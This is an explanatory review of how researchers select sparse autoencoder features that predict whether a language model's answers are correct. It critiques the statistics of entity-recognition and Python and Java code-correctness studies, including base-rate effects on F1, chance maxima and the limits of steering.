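# Selecting sparse autoencoder features that predict whether a language model's answer is correct

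## What it means for a feature to predict correctness

A large language model turns a prompt into an answer using long lists of numbers, called activations, that are hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to reconstruct those activations from a few active units out of a very large set. Each unit is a feature, and it has one activation, zero or positive, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as a language or a formatting habit. Some are more active when the model's answer is right, and others when it is wrong. Several research groups have looked for these features, hoping to flag errors before anyone acts on them or to push the model towards better answers.

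To find features that predict correctness, a researcher collects a model's answers, marks each one right or wrong, and looks for features whose activations correlate with the marks. An SAE has tens of thousands of features for each layer of the model, while the researcher has perhaps a few thousand answers and sometimes only a hundred, so some features will correlate with the marks by chance. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading commercial systems, so it may not apply to language models in general.

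### From the residual stream to a feature

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process text token by token. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the causal mask, a rule that lets information flow only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "the bat flew away" and "the bat snapped in two", the vectors at "bat" are identical because the model has no access to the later words.

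An SAE takes the vector $x$ at one token in one layer and works in two steps. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

The encoder, on the left, computes one number per feature, and the function $\sigma$ then sets nearly all of them to zero. JumpReLU, one common choice for $\sigma$, keeps a number only if it exceeds its feature's learned threshold. TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers at each token and zeroes the rest. The decoder, on the right, rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x}$, which is a constant vector plus the sum of the features' decoder directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. A feature's decoder direction is its column of $W_{dec}$.

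Training a JumpReLU autoencoder means making this loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second counts the nonzero features (the L0), and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each. A TopK autoencoder doesn't need the second term because $k$ fixes the count. Neither term depends on whether answers are correct, so any feature that tracks correctness is a by-product of training, and there is no guarantee that one will exist.

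The choice of $\sigma$ also affects feature selection. Under TopK, a feature can be zero at a token only because $k$ others were stronger there, so any statistic that counts how often a TopK feature is active partly reflects this competition. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained TopK autoencoders and then converted them to a threshold rule, partly to avoid this competition.

The autoencoder's reconstruction is also never perfect. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, point out that no analysis of features can examine the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$. If part of the information about correctness is in that error, no method of selecting features will find it.

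### The autoencoders in use

Few researchers train their own sparse autoencoders. The main studies of correctness mostly use two open collections from 2024. The original Gemma Scope covers Google's Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope (He et al.) contains 256 autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, each with 32K or 128K features.

Newer collections cover larger models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced autoencoders for every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues list widths of 16k and 256k features at every layer, with a target of about 10 or 100 active features per token. Four layers of each model also have widths of 64k and 1m and an intermediate target of 50. The model card, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, recommends a width of 64k or 256k at the intermediate sparsity, but a researcher who wants to search every layer can't use those settings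 because only four layers have them.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) released TopK autoencoders for all layers of seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, with 50 or 100 active features per token. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released autoencoders for one layer each of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Chanin, in *Gemma 4 SAEs*, put an autoencoder for the newer Gemma 4 31B on Neuronpedia, a public feature browser. Published work now usually uses Gemma Scope 2, with Llama Scope as a check on a second model family, as in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

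### How an answer gets its label

A correctness label is a score, usually 1 or 0, that records whether the model's answer was right. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher compares the model's letter with the key, and for code, the researcher runs tests on the program. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, gave Gemma 2 2B short Python problems with three tests each. A program earned a 1 only if it passed all three, so one that passed two got the same label as one that passed none. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, include HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for which a refusal counts as correct. There is little reason to expect the same features to predict both a refusal and a working program.

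A label also applies only to a particular model, prompt and way of generating text. Tahimic and Cheng set the sampling temperature to zero, so the model always takes the most likely next token and gives a single answer to each problem. With random sampling, the model can get the same problem right on one run and wrong on another. A feature read before the answer begins could then, at best, track the model's chance of success.

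Labels can also be continuous. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) labels each option of a multiple-choice question with the ideal probability minus the probability the model gave it. A correct option that the model gave a probability of 0.3 gets a label of 0.7, and a wrong option it gave 0.6 gets −0.6. These labels measure the error in the model's confidence, which can be large even when the model picks the right answer.

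### Where to read a feature

With labels in hand, the researcher has to decide at which tokens to read the features, and that decides what information can reach them.

Tahimic and Cheng read features at the last prompt token, just before the program begins, reasoning that the end of an instruction tends to gather information about the whole question. A feature at this position predicts the correctness of an answer the model has not yet written. It can reflect how hard or unfamiliar the problem is, or what the model is about to write, but it cannot detect a mistake the model makes later, while writing the program. One-letter answers are a partial exception, because the model computes the letter from the vector at the last prompt token. That vector may already contain the model's choice, but it cannot contain anything that follows the choice.

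Cho and colleagues read the generated tokens instead. Features there can respond to what the model has written so far, including a wrong step. But an answer of 200 tokens yields 200 activations per feature, which the researcher has to pool into one number, usually by taking the maximum or the mean. The maximum preserves a brief spike that the mean would dilute. However, the maximum also tends to rise with the number of tokens, so if wrong answers run longer than right ones, a feature with no bearing on correctness can correlate with error through length alone. The effect of the pooling rule varies in practice. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, a study of feature labels across languages and scripts, found the same order of effects under last-token and mean pooling, but only last-token reading cleanly separated the test conditions from their baselines.

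The remaining approach is to read the activations on each candidate answer. Miao and colleagues run the model once per option, with the option appended to the question, and average the activations over the option's tokens. They use the whole activation vector rather than SAE features, but the same method would work for features. It allows right and wrong answers to the same question to be compared. A feature that responds only to the question's difficulty has about the same value on all four options, so it cannot separate them. At the last prompt token, by contrast, difficulty may be most of what features can reveal about correctness. Reading candidates requires a list of them, and it tests whether the model's activations distinguish a right answer that someone else has supplied, which is quite different from testing whether the model's own answer is right.

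### Four scores that disagree

Once each answer has a label $y$ and each feature has one pooled activation $z$ per answer, researchers rank the features with one of four scores.

Pearson correlation is the covariance of $z$ and $y$ divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how well a straight line fits the relationship between $z$ and $y$. Cho and colleagues favour it partly because a program can compute it from a few running sums, without storing any activations.

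The t-statistic compares the average activation on correct and on wrong answers and divides the difference by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2/N_c + \sigma_w^2/N_w}}.$$

Here $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $N$ are the mean, standard deviation and number of answers in each class.

The separation score is the share of correct answers on which the feature is active minus the share of wrong answers on which it is active. For a feature that should signal errors, the subtraction is reversed. The score does not account for how strongly the feature activates.

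Mutual information measures how much knowing the feature's state $a$ reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I = \sum_{a,y} P(a,y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a,y)}{P(a)\,P(y)}.$$

The mutual information between a feature and correctness ranges from 0 to 1 bit when right and wrong answers are equally common. It has no sign, so you can't tell from a high value whether the feature is associated with right or wrong answers.

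The table below shows these scores for three invented features on ten answers, five correct and five wrong. Mutual information here uses only whether the feature is active, and the standard deviations divide by the number of values.

| Feature | On correct answers | On wrong answers | Correlation | t | t, non-zero values only | Separation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 0.81 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
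| Switch-like | 1, 2, 2, 3, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0.57 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.61 |
| Rare | 0, 0, 0, 8, 9 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0.45 | 1.6 | 29.1 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

Correlation and the ordinary t-statistic both rank the graded feature first. When the two classes are the same size, t rises and falls with the correlation, so the two rankings can differ only when the classes are unequal. Separation ranks the graded feature last, because it is active on every answer, and ranks the switch-like feature first by a wide margin. Mutual information agrees with separation, but only because of the on/off coding. If "active" meant 6 or above for the graded feature, its mutual information would also be 0.61 bits.

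The column for non-zero values is there because Tahimic and Cheng's t-statistic uses the mean and standard deviation of non-zero activations only, while $N$ remains the number of all answers in the class. Read literally, the formula divides the spread of a few values by a much larger count, which shrinks the standard error. With only three activations, the rare feature goes from last place to a score of 29. Whether this affected their results depends on how often their chosen features are active, and anyone who reuses the formula should check this for their own features.

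### Measuring a predictor

A researcher turns a chosen feature into a predictor by setting a threshold and flagging every answer on which the feature's activation exceeds it. When the goal is to detect wrong answers, precision ($P$) is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall ($R$) is the share of wrong answers that are flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high.

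F1 has a weakness that matters for nearly every result on this subject: it depends on the base rate, the share of answers that belong to the class before any prediction. Flag everything, and recall is 1 while precision equals the base rate $p$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot p \cdot 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

Predicting that every answer is wrong gives an F1 score of 0.67 when half the answers are wrong, 0.82 when 70 per cent are and 0.95 when 90 per cent are, without using any information from the model. Jørgensen and Hansen use a version of F1 that corrects for the base rate, because ordinary F1 scores aren't comparable between labels of different frequency. Correctness studies mostly report ordinary F1.

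AUROC avoids this problem because a constant guess gets 0.5 whatever the base rate. It is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. The invented features above have AUROCs of 0.98, 0.86 and 0.64. Sparse features are at a disadvantage because most pairs are tied at zero. For example, a feature that is active on a tenth of the wrong answers and none of the right ones has an AUROC of only 0.55, even though every answer it flags is wrong.

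F1 and AUROC can give very different impressions of the same feature. Tahimic and Cheng report an F1 of 0.821 for the feature that best signals faulty programs, with a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985, and call the detection reliable. But the feature's AUROC is about 0.6, and flagging every program would give the same F1 if 69.6 per cent of them failed. The high recall also suggests that the threshold flags almost every program.

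### The best of sixteen thousand

The largest correlation in a big dictionary is large partly because the dictionary is big. Suppose that none of $D$ features has anything to do with correctness. Each one's correlation with the labels over $n$ answers will still miss zero a little, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A normal variable exceeds $t$ standard deviations with a probability of very roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$, so among $D$ independent features the highest should lie near the point where $D e^{-t^2/2} = 1$. Solving for $t$ and converting back to a correlation gives

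$$r_{max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln D}{n}}.$$

For one layer with $D = 16{,}384$ features, this estimate is about 0.07 at $n = 4{,}000$ and about 0.42 at $n = 108$, the sample sizes Cho and colleagues give for two of their benchmarks. Searching all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B raises $D$ to about 426,000 and the estimates to 0.08 and 0.49. The number of features hardly affects the estimate because it enters through a logarithm, but the number of answers affects it a great deal. A correlation of 0.15 therefore deserves attention with 4,000 answers, while 0.4 is what noise would produce with 108.

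The formula assumes that features are independent and their activations roughly normal. Even under those assumptions, it overestimates the chance maximum by about a tenth at this $D$. Real features violate both. Neighbouring layers contain near-copies of the same feature, so there are fewer independent features and the chance maximum is lower. Activations are also sparse rather than normal, which is harder to allow for. If 10 to 20 of 16,384 features are active at a token, the average feature is active at about one token in a thousand, so its correlation with anything depends on a handful of answers.

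The direction of the error depends on the base rate. Suppose 5 of 100 answers are correct and a feature is active on just one answer. If that answer is correct, the correlation is 0.44. The formula gives 0.44 as the chance maximum over the whole dictionary of 16,384 features, yet every feature of this kind has a one-in-twenty chance of reaching it. With balanced labels the error goes the other way, because a feature active on only one of 108 answers cannot have a correlation above 0.10. The formula is therefore useful as a rough warning of how large chance correlations can get, but it is a poor significance test. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search gives a better estimate of the chance maximum for a particular dataset, and measuring the chosen features on answers not used to choose them is better still.

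### Predicting and causing

A feature can pass all these checks and still have no influence on whether the model is right. For example, a feature might be active on questions about obscure medieval treaties. The model often gets these questions wrong, so the feature predicts errors, even on new data, but reducing its activation would not give the model the facts it lacks.

The usual test of whether a feature causally affects answers is steering, which adds the feature's decoder direction $d$ to the residual stream while the model generates, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha d$ for some strength $\alpha$, and checks whether the answers change. Prediction uses the feature's activation, which comes from the encoder, while steering uses its direction, which comes from the decoder, so a feature that is good for one may not be good for the other. Tahimic and Cheng choose separate features for the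 two tasks, by t-statistic for prediction and by separation score for steering. Cho and colleagues use correlation only to propose candidate features, then test for causation by intervening on them.

Research on multilingual models gives a clear example of the gap between predicting an output and controlling it. Qian and Scherrer looked for the point at which a multilingual model's output language becomes fixed. In the later layers, sparse features distinguished related target languages well, but interventions at the same token did not change the output language. In the middle layers, they found a signal that did change it, but no set of sparse features could reproduce that signal.

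Miao and colleagues report that removing single SAE features had negligible effects on correctness, while a probe (a classifier trained on the whole activation vector) predicted correctness well enough to raise accuracy. Their method, which they call steering, adds the probe's predictions to the probabilities of the answer options and does not change the residual stream. The gain is therefore good evidence that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that anything in them causes it.

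A successful intervention also does not prove that a feature represents correctness. Many of the features that Cho and colleagues select on multiple-choice tasks relate to structured output. Amplifying such a feature could raise the score simply by getting the model to answer in the expected format.

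## Single features that forecast errors: known entities and Python programs

The usual procedure for finding correctness features grew out of a narrower search for activations that indicate whether a language model has any information about the person or thing in a question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters for features that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They then searched instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, for features that separate right answers from wrong ones. About a year later, Tahimic and Cheng applied most of the same procedure to Python programs.

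### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues took 34,734 entities from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts: 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. They took a few attributes of each entity, such as a film's director or a player's birthplace, and had the model complete sentences like "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that the labels are rough, because a model can guess an attribute of an unfamiliar entity or fail on the few attributes tested for a familiar one.

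Half the entities went into the selection set, a tenth into the validation set and the rest into the test set. The researchers read every feature in every layer at the last token of the entity's name, the first point at which the model has seen the whole name. They then computed each feature's separation score for each entity type on its own, and ranked features by the lowest of the four scores. In symbols, with $s^{t}_{l,j}$ for the separation score of feature $j$ in layer $l$ on entity type $t$, the chosen feature is

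$$\arg\max_{l,j}\; \min_{t}\; s^{t}_{l,j}.$$

Suppose one feature scores 0.8 on players but 0.1 on songs, films and cities, while another scores 0.4 on all four. Their averages are fairly close, at 0.275 and 0.4, but the minimum favours the second feature by four to one. Taking the minimum also greatly reduces the risk of selecting a useless feature by chance in a search through hundreds of thousands. If a useless feature has a probability $\varepsilon$ of reaching some score on one entity type by luck, its probability of reaching it on all four is about $\varepsilon^4$.

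Before choosing, Ferrando and colleagues removed every feature that was active on more than 2 per cent of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. Without this filter, the search could have selected a feature for something common, such as capitalized words, only because familiar names happened to contain more of it. But the filter may also have excluded a general signal of confidence, which might well be active on more than 2 per cent of tokens.

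The best features were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, scores peaked around layer 9 of 26. The top feature for unknown entities was active on the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" (a film) and "Turquoise Submarine" (a Beatles song), while the top feature for known entities was active on the real names. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern across layers.

As a check, they tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53 per cent of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 76 per cent in Llama. The known-entity feature was active on 6, 22 and 13 per cent respectively, though some of those activations may be correct because new songs can share titles with old ones. The unknown-entity feature was inactive on nearly half of the titles in both Gemma models, so it is a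 poor way to detect whether any single name is unknown.

They also considered whether the features might only reflect how predictable each token is, since the words in a famous title are easy to predict from one another. On general web text, the correlation between a feature's activation and the probability the model gave the token was never above 0.07. This is weaker evidence against that explanation than it seems, because the two Gemma 2 2B features are active on only about 0.5 per cent of tokens. If token probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.4, a feature that rare would have a correlation of only about −0.05 even if its tokens were 0.3 less probable than the rest. Comparing known and unknown names with equally predictable tokens would be a stronger test.

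### Making a model refuse

To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned versions of the models. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities and counted refusals such as "I don't have access to that information". The autoencoders came from the base models, which have had only the initial training on text, so the directions had to still work after instruction tuning.

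The directions did carry over. Adding the unknown-entity direction at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the question made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time, for all four entity types. It even made the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. Altering the model's weights so that no layer could write in this direction greatly reduced refusals. The known-entity direction lowered refusals slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama.

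When steering towards "known" did work, the model invented facts. It normally refused to answer questions about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but with steering it gave him a baseball career and a birthday in August 1994. Steering can change whether the model attempts an answer, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. Refusals are therefore easy to induce by steering, because they require no knowledge of the subject.

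The interventions were also large, with chosen strengths between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector. In one series of examples, the unsteered model gave a birthplace for an unfamiliar player, but it refused to answer at strengths of 200 to 400. At 500 it described him as a professional soccer player instead, and at higher strengths its text started to break down.

Ferrando and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads, the components of a transformer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads copy attributes from the end of a name to the place where the answer begins. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced attention to the name, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it. To test whether steering with any feature would reduce attention, they compared the unknown-entity feature with ten random features.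 It reduced attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama. In Gemma 2 9B, it reduced attention significantly more than only one of the ten, while the second-ranked feature did so for nine.

Asking the model directly was less informative. Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities when asked questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" Steering shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" in the expected direction, though only slightly for unknown entities.

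### From unknown names to wrong answers

A model can recognize a name and still answer incorrectly. A film counts as known when the model gets two of its six attributes right, so the model may be wrong about the other four. Ferrando and colleagues therefore searched again, using the correctness of each answer as the label. They used instruction-tuned models, left out refusals and read the features at the last prompt token, just before the answer. They ranked features by t-statistic, to capture differences in how strongly a feature is active, and again took each feature's lowest score across entity types.

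This search was much narrower. It used the older Gemma 2B and an autoencoder for one of its 18 layers, because no Gemma Scope autoencoder existed for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. It also left out basketball players, because the model refused nearly all questions about them. In Gemma 2 9B, where autoencoders were available for three layers, the search found similar features.

The best feature in Gemma 2B predicted wrong answers in the test set with an AUROC of 0.732. With a threshold set on validation data, its F1 score was 0.72. Calling every answer wrong would give the same F1 if 56 per cent of the answers were wrong, so the AUROC is more useful. The AUROC may still be somewhat inflated if it pools films, cities and songs, because a feature could then score higher by being more active on the type the model most often gets wrong.

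This feature's behaviour in ordinary web text makes it convincing. It is most active there on passages about missing information, such as a shooting "for reasons unknown", a fire whose cause is still under investigation, a release date "TBA", or a patient whose condition the hospital did not disclose. It seems reasonable that such a feature would be active when the model lacks an answer. But the questions were all short factual ones about named entities, and Ferrando and colleagues report no steering with this feature, so it is a predictor on one type of task rather than a general error signal.

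### The same procedure for code

Tahimic and Cheng applied the procedure to MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a benchmark of 1,000 short programming tasks. Each prompt contained a problem description, three test cases and the comment "# Solution:", which gets a base model to start writing code. They used 50 per cent of the problems for selecting features, 10 per cent for setting thresholds and steering strengths, and 40 per cent for testing. They kept the 2 per cent filter and searched all 26 layers of the base version of Gemma 2 2B.

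The search produced four features. The feature with the highest t-statistic for wrong programs (5.68) was in layer 19, and the one with the highest for right programs (5.09) was in layer 16. For steering, the feature with the best separation score for right programs (0.221) was in layer 16, and the one with the best for wrong programs (0.201) was in layer 25. Both scores indicate much less exclusive activation than Ferrando and colleagues describe for their best entity features.

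Ferrando and colleagues chose features that worked on several entity types. Tahimic and Cheng lacked this safeguard, since they had one benchmark and ranked features by a single score. They could have divided MBPP by topic, for example into problems about strings, lists and arithmetic, and required a feature to work on each. Without such a requirement, one high score that arose by chance is enough for a feature to be selected. If $D$ = 426,000 features had no relation to correctness, the highest t-statistic among them would be about 5.1, by the rough estimate $\sqrt{2 \ln D}$. This is almost exactly the score of the feature for correct programs. The selection scores alone therefore can't rule out chance, and the evidence has to come from the test set.

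The labels can also be wrong, because a program can pass all three MBPP tests and still fail on other inputs. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which investigates whether a model's internal computation can reveal if its code is correct, points out that unit tests take a lot of work to write and cover few edge cases.

### The asymmetry disappears

The feature that predicts correct programs and the one that detects errors both have an AUROC of about 0.6, so they rank programs about equally well. Their F1 scores differ, at 0.504 for the correctness feature and 0.821 for the error detector, and the most likely reason is the base rate. Tahimic and Cheng instead conclude that the model represents errors as detectable anomalies and has no corresponding representation of correctness.

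The model solved 29.9 per cent of the problems, so 70.1 per cent of its programs were wrong. Calling every program incorrect would give an F1 of 0.824, slightly better than the 0.821 of the supposedly reliable feature for detecting incorrect programs. Calling every program correct would give 0.460, a little worse than the 0.504 of the supposedly failed feature for detecting correct ones.

These constant-guess scores are not in the paper. They and the calculations that follow are the author's own arithmetic from the published rates, on the assumption that the test set has the reported pass rate. The percentages in the paper fit a test set of 388 programs, 116 of them right and 272 wrong, and that makes it possible to work out roughly how many programs each feature flagged:

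| Feature | Right programs flagged (of 116) | Wrong programs flagged (of 272) | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts incorrect | 113 | 268 | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Predicts correct | 96 | 169 | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 | 0.460 |

The error detector flags 268 of the 272 wrong programs, but also 113 of the 116 right ones. A developer who used it as an alarm to decide which programs to review, as Tahimic and Cheng suggest, would review 381 of the 388 programs.

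The feature for correct programs would give a better warning of errors. It leaves 123 programs unflagged, and about 103 of those (84 per cent) are wrong, compared with 70 per cent of all programs. A developer who reviewed only these 123 would still miss most of the errors.

A threshold tuned for F1 ends up flagging nearly everything because flagging one more program usually raises F1. For the error detector, F1 equals twice the number of wrong programs flagged, divided by the number of wrong programs plus the number of flagged programs. Flagging one more program with a probability $q$ of being wrong adds, on average, $2q$ to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 whenever $q$ is greater than half the current F1. With an F1 of 0.82, flagging any program with more than a 41 per cent chance of being wrong therefore raises F1. The average program has a 70 per cent chance of being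 wrong, and a weak feature rarely lowers that to 41 per cent.

For the feature that predicts correct programs, the cut-off is about 25 per cent and the average chance of being correct is 30 per cent, so even weak evidence puts many programs below the cut-off. If Tahimic and Cheng set both thresholds to maximize F1, two equally weak features would produce this kind of asymmetry.

The same explanation fits the instruction-tuned model's results. Its pass rate was 38.4 per cent, which lowers the F1 of a constant guess from 0.824 to 0.762. The feature's F1 fell from 0.821 to 0.772, which put it 0.01 above the constant guess instead of slightly below it. Tahimic and Cheng treat an F1 above 0.75 as reliable, and the feature stayed above that threshold in both models. A constant guess also passes it whenever more than 60 per cent of the programs are wrong.

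The features probably carry some information about whether a program is correct. With 116 right and 272 wrong programs, the AUROC of a useless score would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so 0.6 is about three standard deviations above chance. The signal is weak, though, and 0.6 is clearly lower than the 0.732 that Ferrando and colleagues found for factual questions.

### No code to inspect

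Tahimic and Cheng describe the feature for wrong programs as detecting irregularities characteristic of errors. But they read the feature before the model has written any code, so those irregularities cannot be faults in the program. The simplest alternative is that the feature responds to the difficulty of the problem. With only one program per problem, the study cannot separate differences between right and wrong programs from differences between problems. With several programs per problem, a researcher could test whether the feature predicts anything beyond each problem's failure rate.

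Tahimic and Cheng's evidence that the feature detects anomalies is the list of tokens that its decoder direction makes more likely. The list includes several variants of "none" and "None", along with tokens in other languages. They take the foreign tokens as a sign that the feature mixes unrelated meanings, although one of them, the Japanese なし, also means "none". The list shows which tokens the feature promotes, not necessarily what activates it. It suggests that the feature resembles the "unknown" feature of Ferrando and colleagues, but nobody has tested whether the two respond to the same thing.

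When Tahimic and Cheng raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 1.4, which makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often, the F1 for wrong programs rose from 0.821 to 0.986. Their explanation is that anomalies remain detectable however random the sampling is. But the feature is read from the prompt, which temperature doesn't affect, so its activation on each problem is the same at every temperature. Temperature changes only the programs the model writes and, as a result, whether they are labeled correct.

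A rising failure rate would be enough to explain the increase in F1. When 97.2 per cent of programs fail, calling every program incorrect gives an F1 of 0.986. A failure rate that high is plausible for a small model at a temperature of 1.4, because one badly chosen token can break a program.

The detector's behaviour supports the same conclusion. If the threshold stayed the same, the detector still flagged 381 of 388 programs, and it could reach an F1 of 0.986 only if at least 371 of those 381, or about 97 per cent, were wrong. The score for correct programs fell over the same range, as it would if correct programs became rare. The failure rate at each temperature would confirm this or rule it out.

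### Eleven programs fixed, seventeen broken

Steering with the best feature for right programs fixed 4.04 per cent of the wrong programs and broke 14.66 per cent of the right ones. Because there are more wrong programs than right ones, the percentages have to be weighted:

$$0.701 \times 4.04 - 0.299 \times 14.66 \approx 2.83 - 4.38 = -1.55 \text{ points}.$$

In the reconstructed test set, steering fixed 11 programs and broke 17, so the pass rate would fall from 29.9 to about 28.4 per cent. Tahimic and Cheng chose the steering strength that fixed the most programs in the validation set, without counting the programs it broke. A strength chosen for its net effect might have lowered the pass rate less.

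One proposal is to steer only when the error detector predicts a failure. But the detector flags 113 of the 116 correct programs, so this would spare at most three of them from steering. If steering affects flagged programs at the same rates as the rest, it would fix about 11 and break 16 or 17, almost the same as steering every time. At these rates, selective steering produces a net gain only if more than 78 per cent of the flagged programs are wrong, but only 70 per cent are. Steering only the 123 programs that the other predictor leaves unflagged would meet this threshold, but the expected gain is about one program out of 388.

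It is also unclear how much of the repair is due to this particular feature. Tahimic and Cheng report that the fixes are statistically significant against a baseline of no steering. But at temperature zero, an unsteered model writes the same program every time, so its fix rate is zero by definition and the comparison shows only that steering changes some programs. Their other comparison uses one feature from layer 1 that did not distinguish right from wrong programs. Ferrando and colleagues had used ten random features from the same layer as the feature they were testing, which better shows what arbitrary steering at that depth would do.

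A different experiment gives a reason for caution. Tahimic and Cheng altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in a given direction. Doing this for the layer-1 control feature fixed 5.5 per cent of the wrong programs, more than steering had fixed with the chosen feature. The interventions differ, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but apparently a disturbance unrelated to correctness can fix some wrong programs.

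The same experiment gave the strongest causal result in the paper. Removing the direction of the chosen steering feature broke 83.6 per cent of the correct programs, compared with 19.0 per cent for the control. The model then often wrote only comments or nothing at all. This is good evidence that the model needs the direction to write code, but much weaker evidence that the direction represents correctness, since a model that can't produce code will fail even the problems it could otherwise solve. The tokens that the feature promotes, mainly spaces, tabs and comment marks, also suggest a link to the layout of code, although some of the repaired programs contained a new and correct algorithm.

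The feature chosen for steering towards wrong programs failed more clearly. In the search, it had the highest separation score for wrong programs of any feature in 26 layers. But it promotes variants of the word "eight", and steering with it filled the output with the digit 8. Removing its direction from the weights fixed only 2.2 per cent of the wrong programs, fewer than removing the control did.

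Tahimic and Cheng also measured the model's attention during steering. The share going to the test cases rose by 14.6 percentage points with the feature for correct programs and fell by 12.7 points with the feature that produced the eights. They recommend that programmers put concrete test examples in their prompts rather than long descriptions. That may be good advice, but comparing different prompts would test it more directly than measuring attention during steering, especially since the model had stopped producing programs in one of the two conditions.

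Steering still fixed 2.93 per cent of the instruction-tuned model's wrong programs, or about seven programs at that model's pass rate.

### Features read over the code itself

A feature is more likely to respond to a fault if the researcher measures it while the model processes the faulty code. Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* with GPT-2 Small, an early and very small language model, and Gemma 2B. The programs came from existing collections, so the study tested whether a model's activations reveal bugs in someone else's code rather than in its own answer. Each buggy function came with a patched version, which controls for difficulty much better than MBPP does because both versions attempt the same task.

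For each feature, Melo and colleagues computed the absolute difference between its activations on the buggy and patched versions, and averaged it over the training pairs. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the $k$ features with the largest averages. A drawback of using the absolute value is that a feature 2 units higher on the buggy version in half the pairs and 2 units lower in the other half gets the same score as one that is always 2 units higher. The ranking therefore selects features whose activations change when the code is edited, and the random forest has to learn which of them, if any, indicate bugs.

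The best F1 scores were 0.89 on GitBug-Java, 0.76 on Defects4J and 0.67 on a Java version of HumanEval with artificially inserted bugs. The classes are balanced, so calling every function buggy gives an F1 of 0.667. The HumanEval result is no better than this constant guess, even though it was the highest score of any method on that dataset. The other two results are clearly higher than 0.667, and Melo and colleagues found that they also beat transformer models trained for the task.

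But the 0.89 comes from the smallest dataset. GitBug-Java contributed 90 bugs, and the test set is a fifth of the resulting functions, or only 36, so each one changes the accuracy by almost 3 points. The researchers also tried every layer and several values of $k$ with only a training set and a test set. If they picked the best combination by its test score, the reported figures are somewhat too high.

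They then trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another, which Tahimic and Cheng did not do. Performance held up reasonably well in most cases, though classifiers using GPT-2 features lost more when tested on HumanEval. But they measured transfer by the relative change in F1, which is hard to interpret with balanced classes. A classifier that labels every program buggy has an F1 of 0.667 on every dataset, so it appears to transfer perfectly.

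Reading the code also picks up features that respond to its surface text. In one example, a GPT-2 feature was most active around statements that joined the parts of a web address, which is where the bug was, but it might be just as active on correct statements of the same kind. Melo and colleagues raise a similar concern, citing Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and got features that scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained models. A feature that separates buggy from patched code may therefore reflect patterns in the tokens rather than anything the model has learned about bugs. Running the same classifier on features from an untrained model would show how much of the 0.89 depends on that learning.

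## Small feature sets that detect unsupported statements

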